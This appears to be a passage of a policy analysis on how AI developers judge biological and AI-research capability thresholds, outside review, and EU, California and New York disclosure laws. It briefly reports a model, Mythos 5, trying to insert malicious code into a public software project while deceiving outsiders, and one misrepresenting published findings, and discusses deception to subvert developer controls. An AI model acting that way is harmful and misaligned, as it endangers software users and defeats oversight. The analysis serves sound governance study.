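Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September. It found modest gains over Mythos 5 but the same weaknesses in generating ideas and in strategic judgement. It also found that the model sometimes misrepresented published findings, an error that only someone who knew the field would catch. The specialists had used a version without safeguards that seemed to have worse judgement than the final model, which slightly lowered the company's confidence in its conclusion.

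Anthropic again found that Mythos 5.2, which came out in November, had not reached CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the model's system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the decision but objected to how Anthropic had reached it: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." Mowshowitz thought this usually leads to good decisions, but wanted to know what higher number would have triggered the threshold.

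The results Mowshowitz quotes show why this is hard to work out. Teams had 16 hours to complete a scientific task with the model's help. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario, and 14 of 16 in another, said they could not have finished in that time without it. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Some of these figures suggest that the model is a very powerful assistant and others that it is a poor substitute for an expert, and nobody has said how to combine them.

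Comparisons with earlier models don't settle whether a threshold has been crossed. In June, graders estimated the unaided time at 72.5 working days. The later estimate was 15 days, but it was for a different task, so the drop does not mean that the newer model helps less.

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped using tests specified in advance as triggers and began to require an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained that fixed tests might miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. In its current policy, the company acknowledges a drawback of this approach, that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

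The objection to fixed tests is fair, but Anthropic could still name results that would change its mind. The candidates already include a 4 from outside experts on the scale of help, a plan with no critical gaps, and a result on a test of designing genetic sequences, for which 57 skilled people set the human standard. Mythos 5 did not reach Anthropic's upper mark on this test, which is an average better than the best human's. Anthropic calls the test "necessary but insufficient" evidence of the ability to design new sequences, so even passing the upper mark would not be enough for CB-2.

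A workable compromise would be to publish a short list of such results before testing begins. If a model achieved any two of them, Anthropic would have to classify it as CB-2 or publicly explain why it had not. This would leave room for judgement but make it harder to dismiss each result as it arrived.

Even a good list might not give enough warning. Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' characteristic failures, and is not convinced that Anthropic's methods will detect this in advance. A weakness in judgement provides little safety margin if it disappears when users give the model better instructions or run several copies that check one another.

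### Does the classification matter if the safeguards are on?

Anthropic argues in its June system card that if safeguards have already reduced the risk enough, whether the model has crossed the threshold is "less load-bearing for our overall assessment of risk". The company may then analyse the question in less detail.

Anthropic assumes that its leading models have reached the CB-1 threshold, applies the safeguards and spends its effort elsewhere. This works well. If the classification is wrong, the models needlessly refuse a few questions from some users.

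The argument is also somewhat persuasive for CB-2. Anthropic releases each of its most capable models in two forms. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Since June, Fable's safeguards have covered advanced biological research as well as known weapons. This is most of what Anthropic's plan requires for a CB-2 model. The plan also includes identifying the most worrying routes to a novel weapon and recommending to policymakers ways to detect them early.

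But the safeguards are weaker than those Anthropic recommends for the whole industry at CB-2. Under that recommendation, even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to get round the safeguards or misuse a stolen model, which Anthropic expects to require roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. In June, the company admitted that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of getting at Mythos 5's biological abilities, though it did not think states were prioritising such attempts. A CB-2 classification would have made the gap between the recommendation and the company's practice official.

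Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the filters were off for 11 months in exchanges with contractors, which the company disclosed in its August Risk Report. These figures measure exposure, not misuse, and contractors are a much smaller group than the public. Still, an assessment that depends on safeguards is reliable only if someone checks that they are running.

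OpenAI has handled similar doubts by assigning the higher classification. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks online, as High in biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026, it did the same in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex. By the time Astra reached the Critical level in September, OpenAI was no longer relying on precaution alone.

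The advantage of precautionary classification over Anthropic's treatment of CB-2 is that it brings every safeguard attached to the threshold into force, whereas a company that extends only some safeguards can choose which ones. The disadvantage is that if companies apply the label whenever they are unsure, it soon covers every leading model, and readers learn little about a model from its label.

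CB-1 and CB-2 differ more fundamentally in their burden of proof. Anthropic assumes that a model has crossed CB-1 unless there is compelling evidence that it hasn't, whereas for CB-2 it has looked for evidence that the model has. When the evidence is inconclusive, the default determines whether the model is treated as having crossed the threshold.

A published probability would be more useful than either default. Suppose Anthropic had put the chance that Mythos 5 had reached CB-2 at 30 per cent. Under the reporting rule in the earlier example, that would be far above the 5 per cent needed for a report and just below the 34 per cent needed for a halt, neither of which readers could learn from "does not cross".

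### The AI research threshold

Thresholds for automated AI research depend even more on judgement, because the developer's own staff supply most of the evidence. Until February 2026, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. For Claude Opus 4.6, the company surveyed 16 staff, and none thought that the model could be made to replace such a researcher within three months. If the 16 were a random sample, this result would be compatible with as many as 17 per cent of all staff disagreeing.

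Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a separate report on the model's sabotage risk, as it would have had to do in some form if the model had crossed the threshold.

Version 3.0 of the policy replaced this threshold two weeks later. The closest new threshold covers AI systems with enough access and independence to do lasting damage if they pursued the wrong goals, and Anthropic believes that several of its past models had already met it. The new wording made this threshold easier to cross, which counts against the suspicion that Anthropic rewords thresholds only to keep its models below them.

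The policy also has a higher threshold, for AI that transforms the pace of research. A model can cross it by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It can also cross it through a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as double the previous rate, plausibly caused in large part by automated research.

Anthropic has revised the meaning of "double" twice. The February wording referred to compressing two years of progress from 2018 to 2024 into one. In April, the company clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities overall, not the productivity of researchers. In July, it added that a constant or slowing rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

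Anthropic's own illustration shows how demanding the test is. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient. Together, these give a ninefold gain:

*3 × 3 = 9*

Doubling the rate means achieving two years' gain in one, which is 9 × 9, or 81. If AI speeds up research but does not produce more chips, computing power still only triples. Better methods then have to supply the rest:

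*81 ÷ 3 = 27 = 3 × 3 × 3*

That is three normal years of improvement in methods. In this illustration, research has to go three times as fast before overall progress doubles.

This also explains why staff surveys can give alarming figures without triggering the threshold. When Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them, the average answer was about fourfold, but the company estimated that overall progress had less than doubled. METR suspects that the staff overestimated. People find it hard to judge how long a task would have taken without help, and they may remember successes better than hours spent correcting a model's mistakes.

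In September, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold in either way. Staff did not think it was close to replacing them, and internal measures showed no sustained doubling. But Anthropic had already expressed less confidence in its August Risk Report than in earlier ones, because the most concrete tests were saturated and there were early signs of possible acceleration. Anthropic also said that its indicators lag, so it would struggle to measure a very recent change.

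By November, Anthropic's position was harder to defend. Mowshowitz reports that METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz disagreed.

The disagreement depends partly on what the 1.9 measures. If it measures overall progress, it is barely below the threshold, and the upper estimate is well above it. If it measures research alone, the illustration gives an annual gain of about 24-fold, or 1.45 times the normal rate, and the upper estimate of 3 is exactly at the threshold. The disagreement also depends on what METR compared the current pace with. Under the July wording, research could go much faster than it would without AI and still not count, as long as overall progress was no faster than before.

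On any of these readings, an estimate of 1.9 with an upper limit of 3 cannot show that Anthropic has stayed below the threshold. It is strong enough evidence to justify a report, and the company should say how likely it thinks a doubling is.

### What outside reviewers may see and publish

An outside evaluator could settle some of these disputes if it had the information. METR's access to Anthropic's models grew between June and September. For Mythos 5, it ran its own tests and received a little more information from the company. For Mythos 5.1, it had ten working days with the model and could read the model's reasoning. It also received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed a member of the team that tracks AI's contribution to research.

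METR found that Mythos 5.1 was markedly better than earlier models at speeding up the training of a small language model, where feedback is quick and clear. It remained below expert level on open-ended research and on judging arguments. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

That finding supports Anthropic's decision but does not replace it. METR said it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in the company's policies and had not assessed the company's method of calculating progress. It also used one source that it could not disclose, so readers have to take part of its conclusion on trust.

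Anthropic's policy provides for a fuller review of its Risk Reports. The reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and may see everything except what the law or the company's legal rights require it to withhold. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer must assess the company's reasoning, any disagreements and whether the redactions in the public version are justified. The reviewer may not reveal confidential information, such as a model's design or cost, but the company cannot otherwise restrict what the reviewer publishes.

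The rules on independence are fairly strict. Neither the reviewing organisation nor its individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. The rules on timing are weaker, because the reviewer sees the report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier.

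The main weakness is that Anthropic must commission a review only if a model has crossed the higher AI research threshold and the public report omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The company redacts many of its indicators of research acceleration, so outsiders cannot check the evidence that a model has not crossed the threshold. If Anthropic finds that the model has not crossed it, the policy does not require the company to show that evidence to a reviewer either.

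Since April, the trust has been able to request a review at any time, and Anthropic says it wants to make reviews a regular practice. A better rule would make the review compulsory earlier, when the company can no longer confidently rule out that the threshold has been crossed. An outside opinion is most valuable at that point, and Anthropic says its confidence had already fallen by August.

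## What must governments be told, and how is a threshold justified to them?

In August, Anthropic became less sure that its models were below the AI research threshold, and it published its doubts under its own policy. Laws in the European Union and several US states now require developers to disclose some of this information.

These laws cover both capability reports, which describe what a model can do, ideally before anyone is harmed, and incident reports, which describe something that has already gone wrong. The laws are fairly specific about incidents, with definitions and deadlines of hours or days, but for capabilities they mostly require developers to set their own thresholds and explain them.

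### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has it if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that the model will reach it. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Article 55(1) then requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure.

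A voluntary Code of Practice spells out these duties. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), regulators assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act, but developers may show compliance in other ways. Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must send a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says the report covers the model's characteristics and the developer's work to assess and reduce its risks.

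Releasing a model triggers the report, whatever the tests found. The developer defines its own risk levels and decides which are acceptable, but it must give the AI Office its reasons. If later evidence undermines those reasons, it must update the report. The public may see only a summary without the sensitive details.

The Act's *Recital 115* requires developers to inform the Commission and national authorities of incidents "without undue delay". Under the Code, developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU’s General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Developers must report a disruption even if they only reasonably suspect that their model caused it. These rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to demand information,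 get access to models and order recalls since 2 August 2026.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

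California law sets no capability threshold, but it defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, so a model could pose a catastrophic risk under California law without reaching any of the company's thresholds.

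The law also excludes information that people can already find in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore can't dismiss a risk by pointing out that a competitor's model gives the same answers.

Developers disclose capabilities in two documents. They must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified model. The report summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Normally every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

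A "critical safety incident" can be any of four things:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

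The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. When Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project in July, it deceived outsiders but injured nobody, so the episode seems to fall outside all four categories.

The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original version in December 2025 and an amended one the following March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act shortens the normal deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe one has occurred. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can add reporting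 requirements by regulation. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| | EU Code of Practice | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the capability threshold | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| What triggers a capability report | Placing a model on the market | Deployment, or an assessment of risk from internal use | As in California |
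| Evidence required | Risk assessment, safeguards and reasons for accepting the remaining risk | Summaries of assessments and results | As in California |
| Incident deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| What the developer may withhold from the public | Sensitive details | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger security or public safety | As in California |
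| Largest penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The American penalties are small. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the minimum for the main duties to apply, takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. Both states' power to penalise a developer for breaking its own framework may be more useful, because it makes a voluntary promise legally binding for as long as the developer keeps it in the framework.

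### One finding under three sets of rules

Suppose that in January 2027 a developer covered by all three regimes tests a new model on the four-step attack described earlier. The model raises a novice's chance of getting past the third step, the bottleneck, from 0.1 to 0.5, which makes the whole attack five times as likely to succeed. No previous model could do this. The developer plans to use the model internally for several months before selling access to it.

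| What happens | EU Code of Practice | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator obtains the result | No report | No report |
| Staff use the model internally | No report | Included in a quarterly summary only if the developer treats it as a risk of internal use |
| Selected customers get access | Model Report due beforehand | Transparency report due by then |
| The developer finds the ability only after release | Updated Model Report if the finding undermines the earlier reasons | No new public report unless the developer substantially modifies the model |
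| A thief copies the weights and no one is known to be hurt | Report within 5 days if this is a serious cybersecurity breach | No incident report |
| An attacker uses the model and kills 60 people | Incident report | Incident report, within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York |

No regime requires the developer to tell a government as soon as the evaluator gets the result, which is when a warning would be most useful. The quarterly summaries come closest, but they cover risks from internal use. This finding is mainly about outsiders, so the developer could reasonably omit it unless the developer was considering theft or a malicious employee. If the developer shelved the model, the EU would never receive a Model Report.

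The transparency report published at release might still reveal little. If the developer's threshold requires significant help with the whole attack, the summary could leave out the third step and still accurately state that the model did not cross the threshold. Restricting access would not remove the duty to publish the report, because California and New York count supplying a model to any third party as deployment, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

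In California, the evaluator can also tell the attorney general or a federal authority. SB 53 protects employees who assess these risks and report them this way, provided they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. It is unclear whether a fivefold increase on an unreleased model qualifies, so an employee who reported one would risk their career. New York's act has no equivalent provision, but its new office could make rules requiring prompt reports of capability findings.

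### Do the incident rules work?

Because the rules on capabilities leave so much out, a government may first learn of a danger from an incident. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined whether criteria like those in the new laws would detect real incidents. They built a flowchart of eight criteria from AI regulations and from rules in fields such as public health and finance. They then applied it to ten documented cases, asking what evidence would have been available at different times and changing details to see when the outcome changed.

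| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Escalate, because the case needs international coordination | State-sponsored cyber-espionage with Claude Code; mass-produced sexualised deepfakes; psychological harm to chatbot users; Russian influence campaigns; Russian disinformation planted in AI training data |
| Alert, because other countries should know or may need help | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an AI agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer |
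| Discard | An alleged ricin plot; military targeting systems; an alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The flowchart worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI played a clear part. It worked less well for harms that build up from many small cases. The deepfake and chatbot cases escalated only after the researchers grouped the individual harms. Even then, neither met the numerical descriptions of the required severity in any single category, so both results depended heavily on judgement.

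The ricin case is the closest to the threats that dangerous-capability evaluations address. The flowchart excluded it because nobody had confirmed that the accused used AI. That may be correct, but the question of AI's role comes first in the flowchart, and it is often the hardest to answer early in an investigation.

Gomez and colleagues also read the EU AI Act and SB 53 for the same weaknesses and found four:

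- **They mostly wait for confirmed harm.** Under international health rules, by contrast, a country must report a single case of smallpox. In SB 53, only the category for models that deceive their developers works this way. On stolen weights, the paper cites the law's whistleblower section, which also counts property damage. The reporting duty is narrower still, because it requires death or injury.
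- **They assess each incident alone.** EU rules for banks make firms combine incidents that share a cause.
- **Some thresholds are hard to apply.** "Serious harm" to health has no measurable definition, while California's limits are so high that a breach causing documented psychological harm to 10,000 people could fall below them.
- **They look for separate events.** Some harms continue at a low level across a large population. For these, the researchers propose reporting an abnormal change in the rate, much as an evaluator might report a score that rises faster than expected.

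The study identifies types of failure better than it shows how common they are. The researchers chose the ten cases, designed the flowchart and judged the outcomes themselves, with no independent list of cases that should have been escalated. They also ran the cases through their own flowchart rather than through the laws. The flowchart would escalate help with biological weapons before anyone came to harm, but only once someone had obtained that help from a model in use, so it would not catch the evaluator's finding in January.

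### Two American plans from 2024

Under two earlier plans, the US government would probably have learned of that finding. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. In September 2024, the Department of Commerce proposed making these reports quarterly. A company would have had to notify the department if it planned, within the next six months, to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or acquire a very large computing cluster. The department would then have sent questions, including some about the results of dangerous-capability tests, and the company would have had 30 days to answer.

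Because the reports depended on compute and a fixed schedule, nobody would have had to agree first on how dangerous a capability must be to require a report. But several months could have passed between a finding and the next report. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and the proposed rule never took effect.

The second plan, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024), proposed a clearinghouse. It borrowed the idea from cybersecurity, where researchers who find a software flaw privately tell those who can fix it before announcing it. "Finders", such as developers and independent researchers, would report a capability to a government coordinator, who would pass the important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to respond. In one example, a developer finds before release that a model has a new offensive cyber ability,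 and officials use that ability to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

According to the plan, a vague threshold causes both kinds of error. Companies that fear punishment for silence may report too much and overwhelm the coordinator, while others may report too little if they are unsure that legal protections cover what they disclose. Many of the experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed independently brought up the vagueness of existing definitions. The plan recommends that developers and agencies agree on a common language for sorting reports by urgency, but assumes that the tests themselves will improve.

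Congress has not created the coordinator. California and New York have built part of the system, with offices that receive incident reports and can pass them to other agencies. But neither office has a dedicated channel for developers to report that an unreleased model has gained a dangerous skill. The zoning taxonomy of precursory capabilities, published later in 2024, would also have needed such a channel.

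### What a justification contains

A developer that tells a government "the model is below our threshold" is asking officials to trust both the measurement and the threshold. A justification lets them check each part. For the laboratory test used as an example throughout, it might look like this:

| Part | What the developer would state | How an official might challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Novices want to make a known weapon, and failed experiments stop 95 per cent of them | Is this really the step that stops them? |
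| Test design | 500 questions about failed experiments, on which working biologists average 65 per cent | Does a higher score mean that more people succeed in a laboratory? |
| Elicitation | The version tested, its tools, the computing budget and the number of attempts | Was the score still rising when the budget ran out? |
| Margin for error | 12 points for progress, 5 for later elicitation and 3 for measurement error, placing the reporting threshold 20 points below the action threshold of 80 | What if models improve faster? |
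| Reason for the level | One missed danger is as bad as nineteen needless reports, so report at a 5 per cent chance of danger | Who chose nineteen? |

If a developer states the parts separately instead of publishing only the final threshold, officials can redo the calculation. Suppose a developer does not report a model that scores 55 because the threshold is 60. An official notices that the previous generation improved by 22 points between tests, not the 12 used in the calculation. The buffer should then be 22 + 5 + 3 = 30 points, which lowers the threshold to 50, so the developer should have reported the model.

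Developers have to give more justification under the EU Code than under the American laws. They have to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, how large their safety margin is, and what conditions would invalidate the explanation. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) often calls for methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out. This exception resembles the earlier argument that weak elicitation is good enough for a model far below the danger point.

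SB 53 requires only summaries of assessments and results. However, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This rule is meant for changes like the rewording of CB-2 in May. But the California Legislature set no standard for the justification, so a sentence saying that the new wording better matches the threat might be enough.

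The last part, the reason for the level, is usually the weakest, as with Meta's unexplained 75 per cent cut-off. A government can use a developer's reasons without agreeing with them. If a developer states that it counts a missed danger as 19 times worse than a needless report, officials who think it is 99 times worse can lower the reporting threshold to a 1 per cent chance of danger.

### How secrecy limits checking

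Some of this evidence would help an attacker, who could learn from a published test which questions matter and could follow a detailed account of elicitation to get the same help from the model. Developers therefore have good reason to withhold test questions, model answers and methods. They can usually publish the score, the number of attempts, the margin of error and the threshold, because no one could learn how to do harm from these.

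The threat model is harder to disclose. A developer that announces its model gets novices past a particular step tells attackers where the model is most useful. If the developer withholds the step, outsiders can still check the arithmetic, but they can't judge whether the step is a bottleneck, so they can't tell what the score means.

California and New York let the developer decide what to redact from its published reports. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years. Neither law requires it to send the original to the state automatically, so officials may see no more than the public does. A company could also cite public safety to remove an embarrassing result, and a reader would find it hard to distinguish this from a genuine safety redaction. Confidential reports about incidents and internal use are exempt from both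 states' public-records laws. Outside assessors sometimes see more, but largely on terms the developer has agreed to.

Governments also have secrets, and their intelligence agencies may know which step has defeated real attackers, while the developer knows only what its model can do. Gomez and colleagues describe a related problem, "detection asymmetry," in which developers see most early signs of danger but often can't see the harm that follows, and those who see the harm can't see what the model did. Neither side can choose a good threshold alone, so officials with security clearance need to see the unredacted evidence and be able to tell the developer, at least in general terms, when its threat model is wrong.

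### Who should set the thresholds?

By late 2026, there were three main proposals. Supporters of the present American approach would let companies set thresholds while the state checks their claims. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, defends this as a first step. It argues that companies hold much of the expertise, and that disclosure gives governments evidence for better rules, which eases the dilemma between acting too early and acting too late. The report accepts that SB 53 should not be the final policy, and that California needs to get better at evaluating models and obtain enough information about serious incidents.

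One objection is that companies gain from loose thresholds and a state can't verify a summary. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups told Senate leaders in September that government must set binding standards because companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules". California's government has moved in that direction. On 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for the state to set baseline standards. The recommendations, which are not law, would also require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and let the state order an emergency shutdown. Testing during training could have revealed the evaluator's finding months before release.

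Another option is a government hazard scale. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an American policy proposal, would have the national standards institute, the nuclear laboratories and the security and health agencies define AI hazard levels and the safeguards each requires. The levels would be modeled on how the US already classifies nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, and would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would publish them within six months, and federal examiners working inside the companies would check the safeguards.

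The UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee similarly argues in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that decisions about acceptable risk must rest with a government accountable to Parliament. The AI Security Institute has expertise but no power to act when its assessment differs from a company's. The report's list of ten gaps in British policy begins with missing definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds, and also includes the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of legal powers to get access to models.

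The strongest objection to a hazard scale is that nobody has a good quantity to base it on. Regulators can classify a nuclear facility largely by how much radioactive material it holds. Training compute is a poor substitute, and capability tests can become saturated within months. Biosafety levels suggest a partial answer, because they rely on expert judgement about how dangerous an organism is and what work people do with it. A government could define the harm it will not accept and let specialists replace tests as they become saturated, but the scale would then depend on the same kind of judgement that makes company thresholds hard to check.

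Mandatory government testing would give officials their own evidence. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for such testing before the release of the most advanced models, whose abilities may be new and where government expertise and sensitive data are especially valuable. It treats reporting separately, proposing mandatory reports for defined critical incidents but "protected sharing" for near misses and warning signals. The evaluator's finding would fall under protected sharing, so the government might still learn of it only from its own tests shortly before release.

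*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would create a new regulator with power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies to test models against government-set standards before internal and external deployment. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would leave testing to independent organisations.

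Capacity is the main difficulty with government testing. An agency needs scarce specialists, secure computers and enough time with each model. If it rushes a test and finds nothing, it may give official approval to a dangerous model. Most of the SAFE AI Act would also take 18 months to take effect, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem because AI is advancing so quickly.

Testing also does not settle where the threshold should be. Under the FRONTIER Act, an independent tester could prove that the new model gets half of novices past the third step, and officials could block the release. But the officials could cite no binding standard to explain why half is too many, and the developer could reply that its own framework allows it.
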